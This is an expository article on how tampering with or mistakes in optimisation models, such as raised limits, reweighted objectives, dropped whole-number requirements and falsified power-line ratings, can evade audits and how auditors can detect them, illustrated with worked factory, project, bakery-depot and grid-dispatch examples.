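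In *dual degeneracy*, a thread on Gurobi's forum, Gary (2016) asked why relaxing a constraint had changed the cost by an amount quite different from its shadow price. Tobias Achterberg replied that the shadow price is only a bound on the change, and gave the example of maximising a quantity subject to the same limit written twice. One copy may have a shadow price of 1, but raising that copy alone gains nothing because the other still holds.

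An auditor can therefore rely more on the ceiling than on the shadow prices themselves. *Falsification-Based Verification* points out that the corresponding inequality holds for any optimal multipliers, even in degenerate cases. Comparing this week's shadow prices with last week's is less reliable, because two solvers could report different prices for the same untampered model.

### How much an audit's tolerance lets through

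An audit that requires exact compliance will reject some good plans. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* explains that solvers need tolerances because their arithmetic has rounding errors, and Gurobi by default accepts a violation of up to one millionth. In the factory, a millionth of an hour is worth 0.00001, so an attacker could gain almost nothing from this tolerance.

Companies may also allow a margin, for instance because nobody knows exactly how long a job will take. A tolerance of 5 per cent on labour accepts plans that use up to 105 hours, so the tampered plan passes. The shadow-price bound caps the apparent profit that can pass this way at 10 × 5 = 50, or 1.9 per cent of the true optimum. The same percentage on material accepts four extra kilograms, worth up to 80. A sensible auditor would therefore set tolerances by value, with smaller ones for limits with high shadow prices.

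The bound applies to the amount by which the plan overstates profit, and the actual damage may be greater. Suppose the factory follows the tampered plan and runs out of labour after 100 hours. If it has made all 25 units of the first product by then, it has made only 50 of the second and earns 2,500, which is 100 less than the true optimum. If it can buy five hours of overtime, the damage depends on what they cost. When a limit protects equipment, as the rating of a power line does, its shadow price does not measure the damage from exceeding it.

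Tolerances on several constraints add up. If the audit allows every limit to be exceeded by 5 per cent, a plan of 21 and 63 passes. It uses 105 hours and 84 kilograms and is worth 2,730, which is 130, or exactly 5 per cent, above the true optimum. The percentages match because the limits multiplied by their shadow prices add up to the optimal value.

The total gain can be larger when the plan has minimum requirements. Suppose the factory has promised at least 70 units of the second product, and the best plan is 10 and 70, worth 2,500. If the audit also allows a 5 per cent shortfall on the promise, a plan of 17.5 and 66.5 passes and is worth 2,695, a gain of 7.8 per cent. A planning model for a whole year may have a labour limit for every week, and a small overrun in each week could pass. It seems worth multiplying each overrun by its true shadow price, adding up the results, and limiting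 that total as well.

Small changes can also accumulate. If the audit compares each week's labour limit with the previous week's and accepts a rise of 5 per cent, the limit can pass 120 hours in four weeks. The audit prevents this if it instead compares each week's limit with a reference value that changes only when somebody approves the change.

Another option is to put the margin in the plan instead of the audit. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, found that nonlinear solvers tend to exploit feasibility tolerances to improve the objective. They tightened the constraints in their models so that a slightly infeasible solution would still satisfy the original constraints, then checked every reported solution with zero tolerance. The factory could plan for 95 hours and audit against exactly 100. Its untampered plans would then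 earn 2,550, so the margin would cost 50 a week in real profit, compared with a false profit of up to 50 under the looser audit. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often jobs overrun anyway.

The auditor has to know what margin the company has chosen. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), which checks feasibility separately from scoring, avoids floating-point tolerances by converting values to whole numbers. It makes one exception and states that tolerance openly as part of the assumption under audit. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 large planning tasks, tests its feasibility checkers on reference solutions and treats the numerical tolerance as one possible cause when they disagree. Before relying on the audit, a company could test its own checker on a few past plans that it knows were workable.

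### Comparing limits with their sources

The easiest way to check for a raised limit is to compare each limit in the program with the document it came from. For the factory, this means looking up three numbers, without solving the program. The comparison also finds a raised limit that does not yet affect the plan, such as a cap of 45 instead of 40, which an audit of the plan would miss.

Two experts made such a comparison by hand for *SCHEDBench* (2026), a set of scheduling problems written in ordinary language. They checked 100 problem descriptions against the original records, including durations and resource limits, and found no errors in meaning. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* automates part of the work. A language model extracts the numbers from the description, and every extracted value must appear in the text. If the text gives a labour limit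 of 100, a limit of 105 would fail this check unless 105 appeared elsewhere in the text, say as a machine number. Testing the optimisation model's behaviour is a poor substitute, because a number that is wrong by a constant factor can pass tests that vary only that number.

Some limits don't appear in any document. A script might have calculated the 100 hours by adding up five workers' shifts, leaving out holidays. The reviewer then has to repeat the calculation from the shifts, and a mistake or alteration in the script can look like an ordinary disagreement about who was on leave.

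Honest revisions make the comparison harder to interpret. Higle and Wallace, in *Interfaces*, observe that the data in practical linear programs are often rough approximations of quantities that are hard to estimate. Dimény and Koltai likewise say that a limit is often an estimate or a forecast. If last week's program had 100 hours and this week's has 105, a supervisor may have approved overtime, or a worker may have returned from leave. The number 105 and the resulting plan are equally plausible in either case.

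To judge the change, the reviewer needs to know who changed the limit, when, and on what authority. An up-to-date roster that still gives 100 hours is good evidence that the language model's 105 is wrong. If the roster gives 105, it confirms the new limit only if the attacker could not have edited it. When a limit changes every week, requiring a named person to approve each increase may be easier than deciding afterwards which increases were suspicious.

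## A factory plan with the objective reweighted

This time the constraints are all correct, but someone has changed the first product's earnings in the objective from 40 to 61:

```
maximise    61x + 30y
subject to  2x + y ≤ 100    (labour)
             x + y ≤ 80     (material)
             x     ≤ 40     (cap)
             x, y  ≥ 0
```

The solver returns x = 40, y = 20, and reports a value of 3,040. The plan needs 100 hours of labour and 60 kilograms of material, so the factory can carry it out. But the first product still earns only 40 per unit, so the plan brings in 2,200. The best plan would have earned 2,600, so the regret is 400.

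Reweighting doesn't change the constraints, so this plan passes an audit of them, as would the plan from any other reweighting, however extreme. If removing a constraint or raising a limit increases the planned profit, the factory eventually runs out of something the plan requires, whereas it can carry out a reweighted plan in full but earns less.

Honest mistakes can have the same effect. In Li and colleagues' OptArgus taxonomy, 18 of the 83 types of modelling error concern the objective. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* gives the example of correct profits assigned to the wrong products. If a language model swapped the factory's profits of 40 and 30, the solver would recommend 80 units of the second product and none of the first, and the factory would lose 200. A check that only confirms that both numbers appear in the description would miss the swap.

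### When the plan changes

With the second product's weight at 30, the plan of 20 and 60 stays optimal while the first product's weight is between 30 and 60. On a graph, plans of equal value lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the two weights sets its slope. When the first product's weight is 60, this line is parallel to the labour limit, so the original plan ties with the plan of 40 and 20 and every plan on the line between them. When the weight is 30, the line is parallel to the material limit, so the original plan ties with the plan of 0 and 80. A 2013 MIT OpenCourseWare tutorial uses the same geometry for a workshop that makes slingshot kits and shields. A pack of shields earns 50, and the best plan stays the same as long as that figure is between 45 and 60.

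| Weight on first product | Plan | Reported value | True value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 and 80 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 40 (true) | 20 and 60 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 and 60 | 2,800 | 2,600 | 0 |
| 61 | 40 and 20 | 3,040 | 2,200 | 400 |

The regret rises in a single jump. The weight can increase by almost half without changing the plan, but a slightly larger increase costs the factory 400. Increases beyond that do no further damage, because 40 and 20 remains the best plan for every weight above 60.

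At a weight of 50, the plan is right, but the sensitivity report is wrong. It gives labour a shadow price of 20 instead of 10. A manager who relies on it might pay 15 an hour for overtime and lose 5 on each hour.

The regret from wrong weights is at most the error in each weight times the change in that product's number of units, added up over all products. At a weight of 61, the tampered model values the new plan at 3,040 and the old one at 3,020. The new plan has 20 more units of the first product, and the model overvalues each by 21, which adds 420 to the new plan's apparent advantage. Without that 420, the new plan is 400 worse. If the finance department is sure that each product's earnings per unit are right to within 5, switching from 20 and 60 units to 40 and 20 can cost at most 5 × 20 + 5 × 40 = 300.

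### Why only the ratio matters

Doubling both weights, to 80 and 60, doubles the reported value to 5,200 and leaves the plan unchanged. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* proves that multiplying the whole objective by a positive number never changes which plans are optimal, including in integer programs. Such rescaling often has an innocent cause, such as a switch to another currency. An auditor should therefore compare the ratios between weights before treating a changed objective as suspicious.

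The factor must apply to every term, though. Converting only the first product's earnings from dollars to cents would severely reweight the objective. Uniform scaling also multiplies the shadow prices by the same factor, so a manager who compares the shadow price of labour with a wage must express both in the same units.

The allowable ranges in a sensitivity report assume that only one weight changes. The first product's range is 30 to 60 and the second's is 20 to 40. Weights of 49 and 24 are both inside these ranges, but their ratio is above two, so the plan changes to 40 of the first product and 20 of the second. If both weights can be wrong, the plan is guaranteed to stay the same only while each is within 14.3 per cent of its true value. Beyond that, the direction of the errors matters. Raising both weights by 20 per cent leaves the plan unchanged, while lowering the first and raising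 the second by 20 per cent changes it to 0 and 80. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, likewise found that direction mattered as well as size when they manipulated electricity-price forecasts.

### Recomputing the value

The simplest way to audit the objective is to recalculate the plan's value with trusted weights. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, describe a similar minimal check, which confirms that a solution is feasible and has the value the solver claimed. When run with trusted weights, the check exposes the tampered weight of 61, because the solver reported 3,040 and the plan is worth 2,200.

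Recalculating the plan's value with the correct weights doesn't reveal the change when the first product's weight is set to 29. The solver recommends 80 units of the second product and reports a value of 2,400, and the recalculated value is also 2,400 because the plan includes none of the first product. The difference between the two values is the sum, over all products, of the error in each weight times the number of units in the plan, so a weight low enough to push a product out of the plan leaves no difference. The reported value isn't suspiciously high either, since it is below the usual 2,600. Dropping the first product's term from the objective, which is equivalent to a weight of zero, would give the same plan and value.

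The check can also miss errors in several weights if they cancel out. With weights of 45 and 20, the solver returns 40 and 20 and reports 2,200, which is what that plan actually earns. But the check raises an alarm at a weight of 50, where the plan is correct. A mismatch therefore shows that some weight is wrong, but the plan may still be correct. Comparing each weight with a trusted price list is more reliable, if such a list exists.

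### Proving that a better plan exists

To find the missing 200, the auditor has to solve the true model or use a dual certificate, which takes only a few multiplications. An example program in CGAL's *Linear and Quadratic Programming Solver*, the documentation of an open-source software library, tests a certificate on three conditions. For the factory they are:

- No multiplier is negative.
- For each product, the resources that one unit uses, priced at the multipliers, cost at least what the unit earns.
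- The limits, priced the same way, add up to the value of the plan.

The true shadow prices, 10 on labour and 20 on material, meet the first two conditions, since 2 × 10 + 20 = 40 and 10 + 20 = 30. They give a ceiling of 2,600, so the plan worth 2,400 fails the third. The plan of 20 and 60 reaches 2,600, so a better plan exists. The gap between 2,400 and 2,600 alone would not have proved this, because a ceiling can be too high. For example, multipliers of 30 on material and 10 on the cap also meet the first two conditions, but their ceiling is 2,800.

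The auditor can also test the multipliers that came with the tampered solution. At a weight of 29, the solver reports a shadow price of 30 for material and zero for everything else. These multipliers prove that no plan can exceed 2,400 in the tampered model. With the true weights they fail the second condition, because the resources used by a unit are worth only 30 at these multipliers and the unit earns 40.

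A manager can spot the same contradiction in the sensitivity report. According to University of Washington lecture notes on sensitivity analysis, the reduced cost of a product left out of the plan is the amount by which its earnings must rise before it is worth making. Adding the reduced cost of 1 to the product's earnings in the model, 29, gives a break-even figure of 30. If the attacker had chosen a weight of 20, the reduced cost would be 10 and the break-even figure would still be 30. Anyone who knows that the product earns 40 can see that the factory should be making it.

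At a weight of 61, the solver's multipliers are 30 on labour and 1 on the cap. They meet the second condition but fail the third, because their ceiling of 3,040 is far above the plan's true value. The multipliers also fail at a weight of 50, even though the plan is optimal. A failed test therefore doesn't yet prove a loss, but it is a reason to solve again with trusted weights.

The multipliers 10 and 20 remain valid when the available labour or material changes, but not when earnings rise. If the first product really earned 45, a charge of 40 would no longer cover that amount.

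For integer programs, a proof needs extra steps such as rounding and splitting into cases, and Cheung and colleagues warn that a short proof may not exist. They designed a file format for such proofs, and the solver described in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) can write files in that format. Each file contains the problem, the solution, the claimed bounds and the steps that prove them. Before relying on the proof, an auditor has to compare the objective in the file with the trusted weights.

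*RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two complete programs. Its checker is meant for when an AI agent has rewritten a trusted integer program, perhaps to make it easier to solve. It verifies a proof that any feasible plan for either program converts into a feasible plan for the other with no worse value. All 240 rewritten benchmark problems passed, with a median checking time of 0.312 seconds. Unlike FLARE, a similar system, RPX does not let the objective change scale.

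This guarantees that the two programs have the same optimal value, but not that the same plan is optimal in both. With weights of 55 and 20, the factory's best plan is 40 and 20, with a value of 2,600. The true program has the same optimal value. The two programs therefore meet the criterion, because the conversion can send every plan to the other program's best one. Converting the plan back gives 20 and 60, the true best plan, but a user who reads the plan directly from the reweighted program loses 400. Bai and colleagues leave to future work a general tool for applying these conversions.

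### How far the weights have to move

Inverse optimisation takes a plan and finds objective weights that would make it optimal. In *Inverse Optimization*, Ahuja and Orlin (2001) look for the smallest change to the existing weights that makes the plan optimal. In one of their examples, a planner knows which traffic pattern would minimise total travel cost and wants the smallest road tolls that lead drivers to choose it. If the original problem is a linear program, finding the smallest change is also a linear program.

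An auditor can measure how exposed a model is by finding the smallest total change to the objective weights that would make a given plan optimal. A plan is optimal only if the weights are a combination of its binding constraints' coefficients, with no negative multipliers. The plan of 40 and 20 exactly meets the labour limit on 2x + y and the cap on x, so the first product's weight must be at least twice the second's. The smallest change that achieves this is lowering the second weight from 30 to 20, a change of 10. Raising the first weight instead would take a change of 20.

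Ahuja and Orlin measure the change in the weights either as the total across all of them or as the largest single change. The table shows both for the factory, with the largest change as a percentage.

| Plan | Regret | Smallest total change | At least one weight must change by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 80 | 200 | 10 | 14.3% |
| 40 and 20 | 400 | 10 | 20% |
| 40 and 0 | 1,000 | 30 | 100% |
| 0 and 0 | 2,600 | 70 | 100% |

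As long as both weights are positive, reweighting can cost the factory at most 400, or about 15 per cent. The larger losses require a product's weight to be zero or negative, which should be easy to spot.

Reweighting the objective cannot make every plan the unique optimum. The plan of 20 and 40 uses 80 hours and 60 kilograms, so it has slack in every constraint. With no binding constraints to combine, it is optimal only if both products have zero weight, and every other feasible plan is then equally good. The same is true of any plan in the interior of a linear program's feasible region. If the solver returns such a plan when the weights are not both zero, the model probably contains an additional constraint or a limit that is too low.

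Integer programs have no comparably short list of conditions. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes a method that collects rival plans one at a time and adjusts the weights until the chosen plan is at least as good as all of them. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025) presents a newer method that solved cases an earlier method could not, and found weights very close to the originals.

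### A plausible weight or a stable plan

The smallest change that can alter the plan, lowering the first product's weight to exactly 30, only produces a tie, so the solver may return either 0 and 80 or the true optimum of 20 and 60. At 29 it must return 0 and 80, but the sensitivity report then shows an allowable increase of only 1 for that weight, compared with a decrease of 10 and an increase of 20 in the true model. If a legitimate revision cut the second product's earnings to 28, the solver would return 20 and 60 again, undoing the attack.

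The weight would have to be 20, half of what the product really earns, to give an allowable increase of 10. An attacker who changes only this weight can therefore make it more plausible only by making the plan less stable. Even a weight of 29 is 27.5 per cent too low, and somebody in sales would probably notice.

An attacker can do more with other models. The Washington notes describe a chip factory whose best monthly plan earns $145,000. A batch of one type of chip earns $5,000. If an attacker raised that figure by just over 5 per cent, to above $5,250, the solver would drop another type of chip altogether, and the factory's true profit would fall by about $1,670. But the one type that the factory doesn't make would have to earn 75 per cent more before it entered the plan.

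A narrow range is weak evidence of tampering, because the chip factory's correct model also has one. A weight with a narrow range is still worth checking first, since even an accidental error of 6 per cent would change the plan. According to the notes, one should never report a solution without its sensitivity analysis.

### Rules written as penalties

Modellers sometimes put a rule into the objective as a penalty instead of writing it as a constraint. The factory could allow any amount of overtime, t hours, and subtract w for each hour:

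```
maximise    40x + 30y − w·t
subject to  2x + y ≤ 100 + t   (labour)
             x + y ≤ 80        (material)
             x     ≤ 40        (cap)
             x, y, t ≥ 0
```

An extra hour of labour is worth 10, so any penalty above 10 keeps overtime at zero, as a hard limit would. With a penalty below 10, the solver schedules 20 hours of overtime and makes 40 units of each product. *Falsification-Based Verification* proves a related result for models that minimise cost. If some feasible plan does not use an activity, setting that activity's cost above a finite threshold has the same effect as banning it.

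The penalty needed to prevent overtime depends on the data. A penalty of 15 is enough in a normal week. If illness leaves only 70 regular hours, each additional hour is worth 30 until labour reaches 80 hours, so the solver schedules ten hours of overtime despite the penalty. In this factory, any penalty above 30 would prevent overtime at every level of labour.

If a weak penalty replaces a hard limit of 100 hours, an audit catches the overrun just as it would if the limit had been removed. But suppose the company allows overtime at a true cost of 15 per hour, and someone lowers the penalty to 5. The solver then schedules 20 hours of overtime and reports a value of 2,700, although the plan is worth only 2,500. This plan violates no constraint, so only an audit that uses the true cost of overtime finds that it is worth 100 less than the best plan. It therefore seems best to keep absolute rules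 as constraints, and to use penalties only where the company would accept the violation at that price.

### When the right weights are a matter of judgement

The cost of overtime can be calculated from wages, but no invoice shows the cost of a late delivery or an unpopular night shift. Even ordinary costs can be uncertain. The MIT OpenCourseWare tutorial notes that in large firms everyone computes costs a little differently.

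Suppose the finance department values the first product at 40, while sales values it at 65 because it brings customers back. The plan of 40 and 20 has a regret of 400 under finance's weights but is the best plan under sales's weights, which give the plan of 20 and 60 a regret of 100. An auditor can't say which plan is wrong until somebody has chosen the weights, so the trusted reference must be a record of that choice.

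Past plans can provide some evidence when no such record exists. Chan and colleagues describe how inverse optimisation is used to estimate preferences from decisions, such as which route a driver takes or which treatment a doctor chooses. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) applies the idea to problems with several competing objectives, to find weights that explain a given solution. If the factory has always chosen 20 and 60 under the present limits, and the second product's weight is 30, the first product's weight must be between 30 and 60, though the plans can't show whether it is 40 or 50.

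An auditor who infers the weights from past plans has to use plans that predate any tampering. People also often depart from a model for reasons it doesn't include, so there may be no single set of weights that explains every decision, and the auditor then has to settle for the best approximate fit. It may be easier to solve the model with a few different weightings and show managers the resulting plans, with overtime hours and late orders listed separately. Managers may agree on which of two plans they prefer even if they can't agree on how much a late order should count.

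## Choosing projects and depots when decisions are yes or no

A company either opens a depot or leaves it closed, and it can't buy part of a van. Integer programs represent such decisions with variables that must be 0 or 1. Suppose a company has a budget of 6 and is considering three projects: a roof that costs 4 and is worth 5, a van that costs 3 and is worth 4, and a boiler that costs 2 and is worth 3.

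```
maximise    5r + 4v + 3b
subject to  4r + 3v + 2b ≤ 6    (budget)
            r, v, b each 0 or 1
```

The best choice is the roof and the boiler, which together cost 6 and are worth 8. If the company could fund fractions of projects, it would choose the van, the boiler and a quarter of the roof, worth 8.25. The linear relaxation of an integer program is the same program with fractions allowed.

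| Budget | Best projects | Best value | Value with fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | van, boiler | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | roof, boiler | 8 | 8.25 |
| 7 | roof, van | 9 | 9.5 |
| 8 | roof, van | 9 | 10.75 |
| 9 | all three | 12 | 12 |

As the budget rises from 5 to 9, the relaxation's best value increases by 1.25 per unit. The true best value stays at 8 until the budget reaches 7, when it rises to 9, and it stays there until it jumps to 12. The boiler loses its funding when the budget rises to 7 and gets it back at 9.

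### Why shadow prices do not carry over

A shadow price is a rate of change, but that rate isn't useful for the three projects because their best value rises in jumps as the budget grows. The rate is zero between jumps and undefined at them. An attacker who raised the budget from 6 to 6.9, an increase of 15 per cent, would not change the best value. But if the true budget were 8.9, raising it to 9 would increase the best value by a third.

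This also weakens the rule for setting audit tolerances. In the factory, the false value that could pass an audit was at most the shadow price times the overrun. Suppose the projects have a true budget of 8.9 and the audit ignores overruns of up to 2 per cent. All three projects then pass at a cost of 9. The overrun is 0.1, so at a shadow price of 1.25 per unit the rule gives a maximum false gain of 0.125, but the actual gain is 3. The other 2.875 is the difference between the relaxation, worth 11.875 at that budget, and the best whole-number plan, worth 9. When yes-or-no decisions have known costs, auditing the budget exactly seems better.

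Changing a cost can also cause jumps. With a budget of 6, understating the roof's cost has no effect until the figure falls from 4 to 3, when the roof and the van together appear affordable. Derval (2024), in *Sensitivity analysis for linear changes of the constraint matrix*, warns that the optimal value can behave very irregularly when such coefficients change, and develops bounds that hold throughout a range of changes.

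Reweighting the objective changes each plan's value gradually, so the best value also changes gradually. The best plan can still switch suddenly, as it did in the factory. If someone lowered the roof's stated worth from 5 to 3.9, the solver would choose the van and the boiler, and the company would lose 1.

### What solvers offer instead

Gurobi doesn't provide shadow prices for models with integer variables, so a report that contains them may be a sign that somebody has dropped the whole-number requirements. But a user can also obtain them legitimately by fixing every yes-or-no decision at its value in the best plan and solving what remains as a linear program. Gurobi warns that these prices reveal very little about what would happen if the decisions changed. In the three-project example, fixing the decisions leaves nothing to optimise, so extra money appears worthless at every budget level.

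The relaxation's multipliers are more useful, because they still prove a ceiling. With 1.25 on the budget, 0.25 on the limit of one van and 0.5 on the limit of one boiler,

5r + 4v + 3b = 1.25(4r + 3v + 2b) + 0.25v + 0.5b ≤ 7.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 8.25.

Every plan is worth a whole number, so no plan can be worth more than 8. At a budget of 8, the same argument gives an upper bound of 10.75, which rounds down to 10, but the best plan is worth only 9.

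Solving the model again with a different number gives the exact answer for that number. *Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Deza, Badilla and Dey, 2026) reports that a tool called OptiGuide does this for every what-if question in Microsoft's cloud supply chain. But a few runs can still mislead. Someone who tried only budgets of 7 and 8 would conclude that more money was useless, although a slightly larger budget would be worth 3 more.

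Deza and colleagues propose a faster method that reuses one earlier solve. Solvers usually prove a plan optimal by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and finds a ceiling on the value of each. For the projects, the cases might be plans that include the roof and plans that don't. The other two projects are worth at most 7 without the roof, however large the budget. If the roof is included, 2 units of budget remain, and a multiplier of 4/3 on the budget proves a ceiling of 8. If the budget rises to 7, the saved multiplier raises that ceiling to 9.33 without further search, which is slightly tighter than the relaxation's 9.5.

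Older versions of this method handled only changed limits, but the new one also handles changed weights and coefficients. Deza and colleagues tested it on four kinds of problem, including depot location and power station scheduling. After a change to one number, the bounds were typically within a small fraction of a per cent, and each took less than a millisecond to compute. An auditor who had solved the true model once could use such bounds to reject a value that was too good for this week's numbers.

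### When the solver stops early

During branch and bound, the solver keeps the best plan found so far and a ceiling on what any plan could achieve. The optimality gap is the ceiling minus the plan's value, divided by the plan's value. According to Gurobi's *MIPGap*, the solver stops and reports an optimal result once the gap falls below a tolerance, 0.01 per cent by default.

Suppose the solver first finds the van and the boiler, worth 7, while the ceiling is 8.25, a gap of 17.9 per cent. It then finds the roof and the boiler, worth 8, and the gap falls to 3.1 per cent. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, it would stop there, at the true optimum but without having proved that the plan is optimal. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, it could stop at the first plan, which has a regret of 1, and still report "optimal".

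Gurobi recommends a small positive tolerance for real problems, because closing the gap completely often takes a long time and computer arithmetic is inexact. So an auditor who finds a small regret can't tell from its size whether someone tampered with the model or the solver stopped early. If a company accepts a gap of 0.1 per cent, for example, either could explain a plan that is 0.05 per cent worse than the true optimum. A longer run on the true model may find a better plan, but it doesn't show why the original run missed it. Comparing the weights with a trusted price list still helps, because stopping early doesn't change the weights.

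A small loss for the company as a whole can be a large gain or loss for somebody else. Grid operators face this problem in unit commitment, the choice of which power stations to run each hour. They often use schedules with gaps of 0.1 or 0.001 per cent, and the choice among such schedules is random, according to *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024).

Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, studied how near-optimal schedules affect prices and earnings, using data on 276 generating units in New England. The cheapest schedule for one day cost about $8.07 million. The first schedule the solver found cost $398 more, or 0.005 per cent, but it raised the electricity price in one hour from $59.72 to $114.95 per megawatt-hour. Schedules with costs closer to the optimum didn't reliably have smaller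 effects. In a more detailed model, Sioshansi and colleagues found a schedule 0.13 per cent from the optimum that hardly changed what individual generators earned. The next four schedules were all closer to the optimum, but the average change in earnings per megawatt-hour was at least four times as large.

*Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, by Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, gives an example in which a grid needs four of five identical generators. The total cost is the same whichever one is left out, but under the standard pricing method that generator earns nothing while each of the others makes $250. In larger tests with a tolerance of 0.1 per cent, the choice of schedule shifted payments worth an average of 0.8 per cent of system cost in one group of cases and 10.1 per cent in another. A different pricing method reduced these figures to 0.01 and 0.12 per cent. A generator's owner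 could therefore profit from a change to the model that was too small to show up in an audit of total cost. It would be worth investigating if the same owner benefited week after week, though a solver can also consistently favour one plan for no particular reason.

### An audit of three depots

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* includes a worked example in which a bakery chain must decide which of three depots to operate and how to supply four stores that together need 370 crates a week.

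| Depot | Weekly cost | Capacity | Delivery cost per crate to S1, S2, S3, S4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aston | $840 | 260 | $4, $6, $9, $5 |
| Brook | $610 | 190 | $7, $3, $4, $8 |
| Carle | $700 | 220 | $6, $5, $7, $3 |

The stores need 90, 110, 70 and 100 crates. The cheapest plan opens Brook and Carle and costs $2,760. The language model DeepSeek-V4-flash wrote eight optimisation models for this problem. One was correct and the other seven had no feasible plan, so an infeasibility check would have caught them. The paper also describes three errors planted in the correct model, one at a time, all of which the infeasibility check would have missed.

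One error swapped Brook's capacity of 190 with store S2's requirement of 110, which raised the optimal cost to $3,780. Solver-based tests caught the error by changing numbers from the description and checking how the solution changed. Raising a capacity should never make a plan impossible, but the model used the number described as Brook's capacity as S2's requirement, so a large enough increase exceeded what the depots could supply. Raising the number described as S2's requirement made the plan cheaper, although raising a requirement should never reduce the optimal cost.

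A solution audit that checks only the constraints could miss this swap. The swapped model opens Aston and Carle and sends 190 crates to S2. This plan costs $1,020 more than necessary, but it stays within the true capacities and gives every store at least what it needs, so it passes unless the audit also rejects surplus deliveries.

The other two errors affected the row that allows Brook to ship only if it is open. Gurobi describes the usual way to write such a rule, with a large number M:

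```
shipments from Brook ≤ 190               (capacity)
shipments from Brook ≤ M × Brook open    (link)
```

If "Brook open" is 0, the link allows no shipments. If it is 1, M is large enough that the link does not limit them. Reversing the link's inequality or deleting its row lowered the optimal cost to $2,150, because the model could use Brook without including the $610 charge. The tests detected neither change.

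The tests missed both errors because each test changes a number from the description, and the linking rule contains no such number. In the description, the rule is only that a depot can ship if it is operated, and the modeller chooses the value of M. Changing Brook's capacity, the delivery costs or the stores' requirements still has the expected effect. The tests also can't look for a missing row if their only list of rows comes from the model that lost it.

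Someone who knows the rule can test it by forcing Brook to close. The correct model then uses Aston and Carle, at a cost of $3,300. The corrupted model still sends 180 crates from Brook, at a reported cost of $2,150. A solution audit with its own copy of the rule would also catch the error, since the plan ships from a closed depot.

If the company opened Brook after seeing the plan, the real cost would be $2,760, the true minimum, and only the reported cost would have been wrong. Losing Aston's link would do more harm, because the solver would then use Aston and Brook and report $2,080, but running both depots would cost $2,920, or $160 more than necessary.

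The link can also fail while the row remains. By default, Gurobi accepts a yes-or-no value that is within 0.00001 of a whole number. If M is 20 million, setting "Brook open" to 0.00001 allows 200 crates, enough for everything Brook ships in the best plan, at an operating cost of less than one cent. Gurobi's documentation calls this a "trickle flow" and offers a solver setting, *IntegralityFocus*, to reduce it. M appears in no source document, so an auditor can't look up the right figure. The auditor can still check that M is no larger than the depot's capacity, and should round the yes-or-no values before testing whether closed depots ship anything.

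### When the whole-number requirement disappears

An attacker, or a language model by mistake, may keep every row but let the yes-or-no variables take fractions. If each M equals the depot's capacity, the relaxed bakery model opens 35 per cent of Aston, 95 per cent of Brook and 45 per cent of Carle, and has a cost of $2,457. Rounding to the nearest whole number leaves only Brook open, with room for 190 of the 370 crates. Rounding up opens all three depots, which costs $3,420 even with the best deliveries, $660 more than necessary.

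An infeasibility check can't detect that yes-or-no decisions have been allowed to take fractional values, just as it can't detect a removed constraint. A solution audit that checks for whole numbers will reject a plan to open 35 per cent of a depot. But if software rounds the plan before the audit, the auditor sees three open depots and no broken constraint, and has to compare costs to find the loss.

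Dropping the whole-number requirement can also leave the answer unchanged, as it would in the factory, where the best plan is already in whole units. *Falsification-Based Verification* compared the official formulations in NL4OPT, a public set of word problems, with the published answers. The two agreed on 189 problems, but in 71 of these they agreed only when the variables had to be whole. In the other 118, checking only against the published answer wouldn't have caught a dropped whole-number requirement.

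Optimisation models written by language models often contain mistakes in their variables. In the OptArgus study, Li and colleagues had experts label 6,292 such models. The experts found errors in the variables of 1,126 models and in the constraints of 571. The variable errors included whole-number counts made continuous, as well as other faults such as variables with the wrong dimensions.

Descriptions often don't say which quantities must be whole, so a checker has to infer it. The number of vans must be whole and litres of paint need not be, but a weekly average of 2.5 vans may be sensible. When *Falsification-Based Verification* asked language models to judge whether formulations were correct, most of the correct formulations they wrongly rejected had continuous variables that the judges said should have been whole. A trusted reference should therefore record which variables must be whole,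 along with the limits and the weights.

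## Power dispatch with falsified line ratings

Grid operators repeatedly solve an optimisation problem called economic dispatch, which sets the output of each power station to meet demand at the lowest cost. The plan must respect what each generator can produce and each power line's rating, which is the most the line can safely carry. The rating is the limit in a constraint, so falsifying it is the same kind of change as raising the factory's labour limit.

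A grid operator sets the generators' outputs, and the laws of electricity then determine the flow on each line. The operator can't decide which line the power takes in the way the factory decides how much labour each product gets.

### A city with two generators

*Compromising Security of Economic Dispatch in Power System Operations* (Shelar, Sun and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when someone alters the line ratings inside the dispatch software. In its smallest example, generators A and B supply a city that needs 300 megawatts. Three identical lines connect A, B and the city in a triangle. Two-thirds of A's power reaches the city directly and one-third goes through B, because that route is twice as long. B's power splits in the same way.

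Both lines into the city have a true rating of 150. Suppose A costs 30 per megawatt-hour and B costs 20. If a and b are their outputs, the program is:

```
minimise    30a + 20b
subject to   a +  b  = 300        (demand)
            (2a + b)/3 ≤ 150      (line from A to the city)
            (a + 2b)/3 ≤ 150      (line from B to the city)
             a, b ≥ 0
```

The line between A and B never carries more than 100 megawatts, so its limit doesn't matter. The only feasible dispatch is 150 megawatts from each generator, which costs 7,500 an hour.

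Suppose someone changes the rating of A's line to 100 megawatts and that of B's line to 200. The only feasible dispatch is then 300 megawatts from B and none from A. It costs 6,000 an hour, and the program reports it as optimal. But B's line carries 200 megawatts, a third more than its safe limit.

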